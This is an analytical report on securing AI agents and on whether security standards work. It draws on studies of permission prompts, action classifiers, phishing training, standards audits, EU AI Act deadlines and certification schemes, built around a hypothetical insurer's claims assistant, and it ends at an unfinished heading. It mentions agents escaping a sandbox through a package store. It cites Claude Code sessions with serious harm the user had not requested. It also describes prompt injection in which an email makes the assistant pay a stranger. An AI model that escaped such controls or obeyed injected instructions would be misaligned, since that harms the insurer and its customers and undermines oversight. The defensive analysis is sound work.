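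Users' habits also change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving each step to watching and intervening.

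That may be right, but the reasons for interrupting have little to do with security. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more confident from the start.

Interrupting an AI agent works well when somebody can undo what it has done. For example, a developer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version. A payment to the wrong account is harder to reverse, because an insurer's engineer who notices it has to ask the bank for help.

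### Alternatives to constant approval

One alternative is to run the agent in a sandbox, which limits what it can do regardless of what anyone approves. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability and any need for network access breaks the isolation. OpenAI's agents escaped through such an exception, the shared package store. Anthropic gives no error rate for sandboxes, and a single rate would be of little use because a sandbox's strength depends on what its operator lets through.

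The second alternative is an automated classifier. Anthropic's version receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which could mislead it, or the documents the agent has read, which might contain an injection. A quick first stage is deliberately overcautious and flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage reviews only the flagged actions and lowers that rate to 0.4%, but it also causes the classifier to miss more dangerous actions.

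A third approach sorts actions by their consequences and applies a rule to each kind. Yan built a prototype that uses a language model to label tools by what they do, such as spending or deleting, and simulated a "never" rule for each kind.

| Reviewer and test | Harmful or forbidden cases missed | Harmless or permitted cases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Testers, 1,053 planted commands | 86.4% | Not reported |
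| Anthropic's classifier, the same commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Earlier classifier, 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
| Earlier classifier, 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | As above |
| Yan's labels with "never" rules | 14% | 4% |

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Interpreting the 11% also requires a false-alarm rate from the same version of the classifier, because a program that blocked every command would miss nothing. For the last row, Yan counted tools rather than actions, and the test was difficult because Yan deliberately chose many hard cases.

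Other evidence for the classifier is weaker. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may also have differed in the work they did. In an outside test of prompt injection, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average with permission checks off, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. With the classifier on, none of 720 attempts against three Claude models succeeded.

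In the example of 5,000 requests, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% means that the classifier would stop about 20 harmless actions, and it would probably stop the harmful one too. If the insurer sends these to an engineer, the engineer has about 21 requests to read instead of 5,000. However, the second group in Yan's experiment shows that a person can approve an action that the software correctly flagged. For a few actions, such as sending customer records outside the company, the insurer may prefer a block that nobody can override with a click.

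The last alternative is to ask only about irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents take appear irreversible, which would leave 40 of the 5,000 requests. The estimate relies on Claude's classification of the actions, nearly half of which were in software engineering. The rule also doesn't cover harm that begins with a reversible step, such as reading a confidential file. It suits a claims assistant poorly, because every successful claim ends in a payment that the insurer may not get back. A limit on automatic payments reduces the number of requests more.

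Some researchers prefer to have software predict what each user would decide. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* reports 94.4% accuracy for predictions made with high confidence. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), which tested requests from mobile apps, a personalised model matched the user's decision 70.42% of the time. These figures measure agreement with the user, so an accurate prediction will grant too much access if the user would. The second paper reports cases where the model made the safer choice, but also a few where the user did.

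### Staff who look for intrusions

Analysts in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks, have much the same problem as developers facing permission requests. Most alerts are false, and the analysts must find the few that are real. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* reports interviews with staff at 17 organisations about what happens when language models help with this work. The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026, lasted 79 minutes on average, and included tasks such as drawing an ideal workflow and rating its risks.

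Participants liked using the models to write reports and summarise threat news, but most wanted a person to make the final decision on whether an alert was a real attack. They rated over-reliance as the highest risk, above invented facts or leaked data. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The ghosts are false alarms, which waste time, whereas a model that wrongly dismisses a real alert can leave an intruder in the network.

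False alarms continued, though. At one organisation, a language model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night, which anyone on the staff could have explained. The participant who described this also predicted that people would check the model's answers, find them right, start skipping checks because it is easier, and eventually leave decisions to the model without having chosen to. Participants blamed this on time pressure, exhaustion and lack of expertise, among other things.

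Many participants wanted models to lean towards false alarms, with people making the final check. This is reasonable for a single alert, since a missed attack does far more harm than a wasted half-hour. But across thousands of alerts, the false alarms add to the workload that, participants said, makes people stop checking. Asking for the model's reasoning may not help much, because one engineer had seen sound reasoning accompany wrong answers.

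One analyst argued for letting the model act when a mistake can easily be undone. If it locks an account by accident, an administrator can unlock it the next day, whereas a delayed response might let an attacker carry on. This approach would suit an insurer too small to have analysts on duty at night.

The study records what practitioners believe, and those beliefs can be as unreliable here as their beliefs about threats. Some participants thought that a language model would always fail on a sophisticated new attack, but Hugging Face's language-model alert system flagged the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The study does not report participants' miss rates with or without a model, so it cannot show whether the attacks they fear missing with a model outnumber those they missed before.

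### The phishing-training trial

Training is the usual remedy for human error, and employers often provide it to satisfy regulators or insurers. The best evidence on whether it works comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation. The trial did not involve AI, but phishing is a common way to steal the passwords that protect AI systems and everything connected to them.

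The organisation randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent each employee a simulated phishing email every month for eight months in 2023. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about that particular email. In the fifth group, anyone who clicked saw only an ordinary error message.

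The trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average. After adjusting for differences between the emails and other factors, the researchers put the relative reduction at 9.5%. The effect is statistically significant but very small. The wording of the email mattered far more: 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about the holiday policy. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

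Suppose the insurer has 200 employees and an attacker sends all of them an email as weak as the Outlook one. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 97.4%. Cutting each person's chance of clicking by 9.5% lowers that to about 96.3%. The insurer gains almost nothing if the attacker needs only one click, and a little if the harm grows with the number of stolen passwords.

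Ho and colleagues also looked at the general security course that every employee had to take each year. People who had completed it in the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue. This evidence is weaker because the course was not part of the randomised trial, but it does not support the idea that having taken the course recently makes someone safer.

One reason for the small effect is that people ignored the training page. More than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Employees who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later than those who received one and did not finish it. They may have been more conscientious to begin with, but finishing a static page brought no such benefit, which suggests that the exercise itself taught something.

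Other studies have found larger benefits. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which mindfulness training, unlike the usual lists of rules, made people less likely to fall for phishing. Comparisons over time need more caution, because the results also depend on which email is sent. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) took its baseline from a round of emails sent before any training. By Ho and colleagues' figures, switching from the holiday-policy email to the Outlook one would by itself look like a 94% improvement in the staff.

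Even excellent phishing training would not fully protect the insurer. It teaches people to distrust unexpected messages, but the claims assistant now reads those messages first, and Li and colleagues point out that people are less suspicious of an agent they have given a task.

### Weak people or weak defaults

Security professionals often call people the weakest link. Others reply that most human errors happen because software has poor defaults and gives people too many decisions. These studies contain evidence for both views.

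The first view explains why people fail even under good conditions. Testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session, before they were likely to be tired. The second group in Yan's experiment had only ten requests to review, each in plain language, and still approved nearly half of those that overreached. Even when an alert interrupted their work, users remained unaware of three in four attacks.

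The second view explains why similar people do much better in some systems than in others. Participants who decided on every action blocked 20 points more overreach than those who first wrote rules. Employees were about 17 times as likely to click on one phishing email as on another. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the main alternative to constant permission requests was an AI guardrail, which users could not always control. A developer who turns off the requests is choosing badly, but has few good options.

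Anthropic offers another comparison in favour of the second view. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests, so they do read when a question seems worth their time. But a developer can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so neither the 39% rejection rate for plans nor the 97% approval rate for permission requests measures how often users detect problems.

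Rested people also missed most of the attacks, so workload explains less than some researchers suggest. Defaults explain more, and an employer can change them. Training changed behaviour by 1.7 points in the hospital trial, the choice of permission system changed it by 20 points in Yan's study, and handing the decision to a classifier raised detection of the planted commands by 75 points. The tasks differ, so these numbers are not strictly comparable, but the insurer should probably spend on limits and defaults before it buys more training.

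People can be a useful check, but a second reviewer who overlooks the same things as the first adds little. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of the commands it blocked. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People do better when they have information that the software lacks. Anthropic examined the real actions that the classifier missed and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, when a developer asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, only the developer knows whether that includes overwriting the shared history of the code. Some of the 52 actions in that test were included because an employee had refused them. The analysts who recognised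 the nightly backups also had information that the software lacked.

So the insurer should ask its claims handlers about things they know. A handler can answer "Approve payment of £620?" without looking at the claim. A form that shows the photograph beside the customer's description, and asks which room the water damaged, makes the handler look at both. To find out whether this works, the insurer can plant 100 false claims among the real ones over a year and count how many the handlers refuse. If they refuse 14, the true refusal rate is probably between about 9% and 22%, and the insurer will have to rely mainly on the payment limit.

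## Audits of the standards and what they require

An employer can meet a requirement for phishing training by training everyone, whether or not they click on fewer phishing links afterwards. Other requirements may have the same weakness. To find out, researchers can assume that an organisation follows a standard exactly as written and does nothing more, then look for the security problems that would remain.

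### Three US standards, line by line

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) audited three US standards: the Internal Revenue Service's rules for agencies that hold federal tax data, the payment-card industry's PCI DSS, and one of the NERC CIP standards, which bind electricity companies. At least three security specialists read each standard line by line and separately recorded every requirement that could leave a compliant organisation insecure. They dropped any concern they could not all agree on. They read the standards literally because auditors often do. All four of the compliance experts who later checked the results had seen these documents used as checklists.

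The researchers found 148 concerns, which they sorted by four root causes.

| Root cause | Concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-defined process: steps that security depends on are missing | 76 | Grid companies must install security patches but need not try them first on a test system |
| Data vulnerability: following the text exposes data | 45 | After a break-in, staff may restore a backup without checking whether the intruder had tampered with it |
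| Ambiguous specification: readers can reasonably disagree about the meaning | 24 | Agencies must review their access policy after a "significant change", a term with no definition |
| Unenforceable control: nobody can apply it as written | 3 | Rules on guards and badges cover staff who handle tax data at home |

Some requirements made security worse. The tax rules forced people to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write the new ones down. Two payment-card items added checks only for companies that had installed a particular safeguard, so a company could avoid those checks by not installing it. About half of the concerns in the tax standard were in a section that the IRS had copied from a NIST catalogue of controls, which NIST had since updated twice.

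Because the standards differ in length, the total number of concerns is a poor way to rank them. Stevens and colleagues considered the grid standard the strongest, and it had the fewest concerns (21). But it has only 79 requirements, so it had about one concern for every four requirements, as did the tax standard (81 in 309), which they considered the weakest. The payment-card standard had about one for every eighteen (46 in 851).

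The experts had time to check only 49 concerns, including 25 of the 28 that the researchers had rated high or extremely high risk. They confirmed 36, meaning that they had seen the problem or its effects, judged another 10 plausible in some other organisation, and rejected 3. The 73% confirmation rate therefore cannot be assumed to hold for the 99 concerns that nobody outside the team checked, most of which were less serious.

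The share of concerns that experts confirmed also differed greatly between standards. Two New York City officials confirmed 17 of 20 concerns about the tax rules, and a payment-card expert confirmed 18 of 20. The grid expert confirmed only 1 of 9 and called 7 plausible. That expert had helped write the grid standards and may have been lenient. But Stevens and colleagues had audited only one document in the grid family, and the expert had a good argument that others fill some of the gaps.

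A concern that officials reject could still point to a real flaw in the rules. The New York officials rejected the concern that the tax rules leave the names of spouses and dependants unprotected, because the city encrypts whole tax records. The rules don't require this, so an agency that does only what they require might leave those names unprotected.

Stevens and colleagues then tried to report the flaws and found no procedure for doing so. They contacted the IRS nine times in three months and received only automated replies. The organisations that keep public lists of software flaws rejected their reports because a standard is not software. The payment-card council accepted one of their recommendations into the draft of the next version of its standard. A flaw in a standard can stay in every organisation that follows it until a committee publishes the next edition, whereas Microsoft could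 repair EchoLeak for every customer at once.

### The case for a mandatory baseline

The list of 148 concerns cannot show whether these standards do more good than harm, because the researchers did not count the problems the standards prevent. *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people who had written, implemented or audited the grid standards. The interviewees had many complaints, but all 22 agreed that the standards give the industry a baseline of security.

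The argument for making that baseline mandatory is strongest for small companies. Seven participants said that small utilities lack the staff and money to work out their own solutions and need step-by-step instructions. One said that small utilities want the regulator to tell them exactly what to do, while large ones want it to leave them alone. Seventeen considered fines essential, and one recalled that one company's $10 million fine had caught the whole industry's attention. The insurer's small competitor in the first section was fairly secure without a certificate because it had one careful engineer. A company without such a person may do very little unless somebody gives it a list of requirements and checks that it meets them.

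Detailed rules go out of date, and a new standard can take two to four years to come into force. The grid standard requires passwords of at least eight characters with three types of character, and one participant noted that this excludes the long, simple passphrases that specialists now prefer.

The rules also allow no mistakes. One participant complained that doing a task correctly 99.9% of the time still counts as non-compliance. At that rate, a utility that must check each of 600 devices for patches ten times a year would miss six checks annually, and each miss is a violation even if the device controls nothing important.

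All 22 participants said that audits take a great deal of preparation, and one knew of a company that had spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence, roughly a year's work for one person. Ten thought the effort was out of proportion to its value for security. Complaints were to be expected, because 19 participants had implemented the standards themselves and the interviewers had asked about difficulties. That makes their agreement about the baseline more persuasive, although people who have built careers on a standard are also unlikely to call it worthless.

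### The same method applied to AI frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) applies the method of Stevens and colleagues to three documents about AI: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI toolkit of the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read the documents, and four industry experts reviewed a selection of the results. The final list had 136 concerns, 78 of them about the NIST framework, 30 about the ICO toolkit and 28 about ALTAI. Under-defined processes were again the most common cause, with 60 concerns. The ICO toolkit, for example, suggests mapping where personal data goes but does not require it.

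Each concern received a risk score,

risk = likelihood × severity,

where likelihood runs from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent) and severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic). Many organisations use scores like this, but they can put risks in the wrong order. The forty false claims in the insurer's earlier example cost £16,000 a year, while the supplier break-in, at £2 million once in fifty years, averages £40,000. The false claims are frequent and minor, so they score 5 × 1 = 5. The break-in is unlikely and catastrophic, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4 and ranks below them, although it costs two and a half times as much.

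The most quotable results are the "compliance-security gaps". According to the paper, the NIST framework leaves 69% of identified risks unaddressed, and the ICO toolkit leaves 80% of its high-risk concerns unresolved. The paper's formula measures something else:

gap = concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns.

Both numbers in this fraction come from the auditors' own list of faults. The fraction leaves out the risks that a framework handles well, so it cannot be the share of risks that the framework fails to address. The gap also shrinks when auditors find more trivial flaws. A framework whose only flaw is serious has a gap of 100%, but if the auditors find nine trivial flaws as well, the gap falls to 10%.

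The paper's percentages do not match its own counts. It reports 49 serious concerns out of 78 for NIST, 19 out of 30 for the ICO toolkit and 17 out of 28 for ALTAI. These counts give gaps of 63%, 63% and 61%, so the apparent differences between the documents nearly disappear. A later passage gives the NIST gap as 56%.

None of the three documents is a security standard, as the paper acknowledges. ALTAI and the ICO toolkit exist to protect people's rights and data, and the paper's main criticism is that organisations use them as security guides. That criticism would be fair of an insurer that answered a customer's question about prompt injection by showing its completed ICO toolkit. However, the paper's examples do not show that the frameworks failed. One example, the theft of data from the health insurer Anthem, happened in 2015, years before any of these documents existed.

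### What current rules require

Several newer documents name attacks on AI. The most important in law is Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and, where appropriate, measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. Stevens and colleagues would probably have recorded "appropriate" as an ambiguous specification.

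No company has to comply with Article 15 yet. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the duties for high-risk systems were due to start. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers. The amendment also cuts paperwork. For example, companies no longer have to use an official template for their plans to monitor a system after its release, which will make the plans harder to compare.

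The delay was meant partly to give companies the technical standards and guidelines before the duties begin, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. This is sensible, since those standards should define "appropriate" more precisely. But the delay also widens an exemption. *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) explained before the amendment passed that the Act is not retroactive. A hiring system marketed before the new date may stay outside the rules indefinitely unless its maker changes it substantially, although systems intended for public authorities must comply from the end of 2030.

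Article 15 probably would not apply to the claims assistant even in 2028, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not home and car insurance claims.

The other documents are voluntary for most private companies:

- **ETSI EN 304 223**, which the European standards body ETSI announced in January 2026, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems from design to disposal. It covers indirect prompt injection as well as poisoning.
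- **NIST's Cyber AI Profile**, a draft from December 2025, applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI.
- **NIST's control overlays**, which the agency proposed in August 2025, adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including agents.
- **ISO/IEC 42001** requires an organisation to assess its AI risks, choose controls and justify any it leaves out. An organisation can earn a certificate without anyone having attacked its AI.

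The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. The Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before the standards they should check against are settled.

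### Taking the claims assistant through a list

The ETSI standard is a good test because it deals directly with AI security. Suppose the insurer applies it to the original claims assistant, which can pay up to £500 without approval. The table paraphrases five of the standard's requirements.

| Requirement | What the insurer shows the auditor | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse threats, including attacks specific to AI | A threat model that lists indirect prompt injection | The chosen defence is a filter that a patient attacker can get past |
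| Give the system only the permissions its job needs, and assess their risk | Access to claims emails, policy records and small payments, with a signed risk assessment | A malicious email turns those same permissions against the insurer |
| Keep track of data, models and prompts | An up-to-date register | The register has no effect on what the model does |
| Test security before release | A report that the filter stopped 990 of 1,000 known malicious emails | A fraudster writes a new one |
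| Log what the system does | A complete record of every payment | The log records the theft after the money has gone |

The second requirement is the most instructive because it is good advice and the insurer has followed it, yet the assistant can still make a fraudulent payment. An assistant that settles claims needs permission to read emails and make payments. It needs no other permission to follow hidden instructions in an email and pay £499 into a stranger's account.

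The redesigned assistant, which takes the payee's account from the policy record, would pass the same check. An auditor could tell the two designs apart by asking whether any text in an email can change who gets paid. The auditor could answer this for the redesigned system by reading about ten lines of code, but the answer for the original depends on how a language model reacts to wording that nobody has thought of yet.

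A strict auditor might still reject the original assistant, judging its risk assessment too optimistic. The standard allows that judgement, so the value of a pass depends heavily on the auditor.

### Judging compliance from public reports

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used software to search public reports of 480 AI incidents from 2020 to 2026. They looked for words suggesting that the organisation had done what the EU AI Act, EU data protection law (the GDPR) or the NIST framework expects after a system is in use. In 77.1% of incidents they found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires. In 99.6% they found no evidence of a data-protection impact assessment, a study of privacy risks that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data.

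Mumtaz and colleagues count the 77.1% as non-compliant, which is too harsh. If a newspaper reported that the claims assistant had overpaid 200 customers, it would probably not mention that the insurer reviews a sample of payments every week, and the insurer would be counted as non-compliant because of that omission. They were more careful with the GDPR, classing 92.2% of the incidents it covers as having insufficient evidence. None of these organisations could have broken the AI Act's monitoring duty anyway, since the study came out in May 2026 and the duty was not due to apply before August.

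In the study, 87.5% of the 24 incidents that organisations discovered through their own monitoring showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders discovered. But the researchers used how an incident was discovered as one of their signs that monitoring existed, so much of this difference follows from their definitions. They also excluded malicious misuse, which makes the study little help with attacks. Its firmest finding is that outsiders can rarely tell from public reports whether anyone was monitoring a system.

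### A scorer that passed vulnerable code

*Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), an August study from the compliance-software company Vanta, had better evidence because the researchers could read the code they were scoring. Three Claude models each wrote programs for four tasks, such as a login service and a page for uploading documents. They wrote one version from a plain request and another from the same request with an added sentence saying that the data was sensitive and subject to SOC 2. SOC 2 sets objectives but does not prescribe technical measures, so the researchers wrote their own list of 12 to 15 checks for each task. The programs met 47% to 88% of the checks after the plain request and 86% to 100% after the longer one.

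The researchers also searched the first 16 programs for four kinds of dangerous mistake, such as a password written into the code, and found none. They suspected that the list was too short, so after reading the code they added five more kinds and searched the same files again. This time they found three serious flaws in two of the programs, all of kinds missing from the original list. One program included a debugging tool that let a stranger run commands on the server. Both let anybody download other users' documents, and one also gave out every stored name and email address.

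A longer list would not have caught everything. The automatic scorer searched the text of each program for particular patterns, and it passed a script that could delete a database without keeping a final backup. The script derived that setting from another one instead of stating it, so the scorer had no pattern to find. The scorer also failed good code, in one case reporting a rule that blocks connections from the whole internet as one that allows them. The scorer and an AI grader that judged the code by its meaning disagreed on 27 of 216 checks, and the scorer was harsher on 21 of those. The researchers re-examined every failure by hand but not every pass, so the number of undeserved passes is unknown.

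In the redesigned claims assistant, the same scorer would find the line that compares each claim with `automatic_limit(policy)`, but it could not tell whether that limit is £500 or £5 million.

Vanta sells compliance software, and its researchers collected only one program for each combination of model, task and request, so the exact percentages are not reliable. Anyone can still find the flaws in the code, regardless of the sample size. The results are also encouraging for standards, because the known flaws appeared only in programs written from the plain request and not in the matching versions where the request mentioned SOC 2.

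### Testing outcomes instead of documents

Many specialists would like auditors to rely less on documents. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose companies use AI. Ten said they had to take other companies' compliance on blind faith. Three thought ISO standards were no longer enough and wanted real-time technical assessments, and two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve their clients. The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own professional contacts, so the interviews are evidence that these concerns exist, but not of how common they are.

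Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what the field should do next. Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh in importance, and specifications for testing AI systems by attacking them ranked second in cost-effectiveness. Three of the researchers helped to design the interviews and work for a company that sells both audits and these tests. They disclose this, and independent reviewers checked the paper with the conflict in mind, but the ranking is still better evidence of interest in such tests than of their value.

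*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for auditing the companies that develop the most capable models, including the kind of company the insurer rents from. It proposes that auditors examine the whole organisation, with access to confidential records, staff and the inside of the models. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and the paper recommends the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

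They also want each audit result to list the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. This would matter to the insurer, because replacing the rented model could invalidate last month's test of the claims assistant while a certificate still has two years to run.

Cost is an obvious objection, since skilled testers are expensive. But a useful test of the claims assistant need not be large. The fraudster in the earlier example makes money only if more than 1.25% of malicious emails succeed. If a tester sends n emails and all of them fail, the insurer can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1.25% once

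(1 − 0.0125)ⁿ < 0.05,

which takes 239 emails. At ten minutes each, that is about 40 hours of work, or 2% of the time that one company spent gathering evidence for its grid audit. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the tester is as good as the fraudster. It is no help against an attacker who steals customer records, for whom a much lower success rate would be worthwhile.

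Access is harder to arrange. A realistic test needs a copy of the assistant with its payment tool connected to a dummy account, which the insurer can build. But the insurer rents the model from a developer, so it cannot let an auditor inspect it, and a small customer has little power to demand access. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. They suggest similar terms for AI, such as letting a few auditors see the most sensitive material on the company's premises. The insurer would then rely on the published summary of an audit that the developer had paid for. To make such audits more trustworthy, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before taking jobs with the companies they audit, and answer to a body that can withdraw their accreditation.

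Comparing test results may be the hardest problem. Two testers can get very different results from the same system, as the published rates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed, whereas two auditors checking the same document usually agree on whether it exists. If customers accept any test result, a company can hire the tester least likely to find anything, but if every tester has to use the same set of attacks, vendors will train their filters on it. A standard could instead specify what the tester knows, how many hours the tester has, and which harmful action counts as a success, while leaving the tester free to invent new attacks. Results would still vary with the tester's skill, so the body that accredits testers could give them all the same deliberately flawed system and see who finds the flaws.

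Some rules in the grid industry specify only a result. Fourteen of the participants interviewed by Sahin and colleagues said that such rules were hard for utilities to follow, and six said that they led to longer and more exhausting audits because companies and auditors interpreted them differently. Sahin and colleagues therefore recommend requiring the result and adding a detailed, optional method for achieving it. For a claims assistant, the required result could be that no text in an email can change who gets paid. The optional method could be to have a separate payment service take the account from the policy record. A small insurer could copy this method, a large one could design its own, and an auditor could test both by sending emails.

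## What happens to certified organisations

Reading a standard can show what it leaves out, but finding out whether certified organisations have fewer break-ins requires comparing them with uncertified ones. The statistics below all concern ordinary computer security, such as stolen hospital records and insurance claims after hacking. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, dates only from December 2023, so the companies certified to it have had little time to build up a record. An insurer assessing whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification makes prompt injection less likely has to reason from the older schemes and from single cases such as LiteLLM, an AI company that was displaying two security badges when attackers hijacked its software.

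### Five basic controls

Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme based on five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection, and prompt installation of updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body verifies the answers. The "Plus" version adds independent tests of a sample of the organisation's systems.

In *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, Such, Ciholas and colleagues examined whether the five controls could work. They drew 200 software vulnerabilities at random from the 10,488 recorded in a public database over two years, and studied four small firms: a finance company, a scientific specialist, a web developer and a hotel business. They reviewed each firm's network and settings, interviewed people there, and worked out which vulnerabilities applied and whether the controls would stop an attacker from using them.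 They did not carry out any attacks, because small firms often have no spare system to test on.

Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 applied to at least one firm. The controls would fully mitigate 95 of these (69%), partly mitigate 40 (29%) and leave 2 unmitigated. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm would stay exposed until the software's maker released a fix. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024) cites an earlier report by Such and colleagues for the claim that the controls mitigate 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit over the internet. That figure seems to count the partial cases as successes.

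Such and colleagues stress that this measures what the controls can do in a firm that implements them almost perfectly. It does not show how many certified firms do so. It also covers only remote attacks with widely available tools, so it excludes phishing, dishonest employees and attackers who target a particular victim.

Within those limits the result is encouraging, because many attackers rely on old flaws and ready-made tools. But none of the five controls would stop a malicious email to the claims assistant. The email passes the firewall as ordinary mail, contains no malware, and exploits no flaw that an update could repair. An insurer can hardly refuse to read its customers' emails, and the hotel in the study could hardly stop guests from connecting their own devices. Because of those devices, more of the vulnerabilities applied to the hotel than to the scientific firm, even though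 the hotel's network was simpler.

### Fewer insurance claims

In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech from October 2024, the UK's cyber security minister, Clark, said that organisations with Cyber Essentials are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without it, and presented this as proof that the scheme works. DSIT's evaluation, published the same day, quotes an older figure of 80% fewer claims, based on 2022 data, and compares certified organisations with those that held the same insurance policy but no certificate. Neither source gives the number of claims or says whether its comparison accounts for the size and type of the organisations.

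Self-selection could produce the 92% even if certification had no effect at all. Suppose that careful firms make one claim per 1,000 firms a year and careless firms make 20. Only careful firms seek the certificate, so certified firms make one claim per 1,000. The uncertified firms are 40% careful and 60% careless, and so they make

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 20 = 12.4

claims per 1,000. The certified firms make 92% fewer claims, although nobody changed anything in order to be certified.

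The example needs quite extreme numbers, however. If careless firms make claims k times as often as careful ones, self-selection alone can produce a difference of at most 1 − 1/k, and it reaches that maximum only when every certified firm is careful and every uncertified firm is careless. A difference of 92% requires k to be at least 12.5. If careless firms made claims five times as often, self-selection could explain a difference of at most 80%, and something else would have to explain the rest.

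Any difference in insurance claims between certified organisations and others could be due to the certificate, but it could also be due to how they got their insurance. Cyber Essentials includes a cyber policy at no extra cost. A firm that received its policy this way might forget to use it, while a firm that bought its own presumably expected to need it. The kinds of organisation in each group could also matter, since a small accountancy practice has less to lose than a hospital, and the figures do not show whether both groups had the same mix.

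DSIT's own survey of 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one offers some evidence of self-selection. Certificate holders thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway, and DSIT suggests that they may be "more predisposed to being cyber secure". They rated their worry about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for the others, though certification may have increased their worry. They are also a small minority. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that about 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, out of more than 5 million that could have.

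Other evidence favours certification. Some holders told interviewers that getting certified had revealed weaknesses, which they then fixed, and 76% of those surveyed said they had taken precautions beyond the five controls. These are people's opinions of their own organisations, and DSIT found that organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their own security. Still, a firm that discovers an open firewall while filling in the form has benefited from the process.

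Clark also said organisations that require certificates from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. In DSIT's survey, only 8% of certificate holders had noticed such a reduction from using the scheme to manage suppliers, and 57% found it too hard to judge.

A better test would use the 35% of certificate holders that certified mainly because government contracts required it, since they did not do so out of an interest in security. Someone with access to the insurance records could compare these firms' claims before and after certification with those of similar firms that did not bid for government work. If claims fell sharply only among the firms that had to certify, self-selection would be a poor explanation.

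In the same survey, 42% of the 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small, and an organisation may have good reasons for an exception. But the insurer should not assume that a supplier with ISO 27001, the more demanding certificate, has the basics in place.

### Hospitals that bought more security

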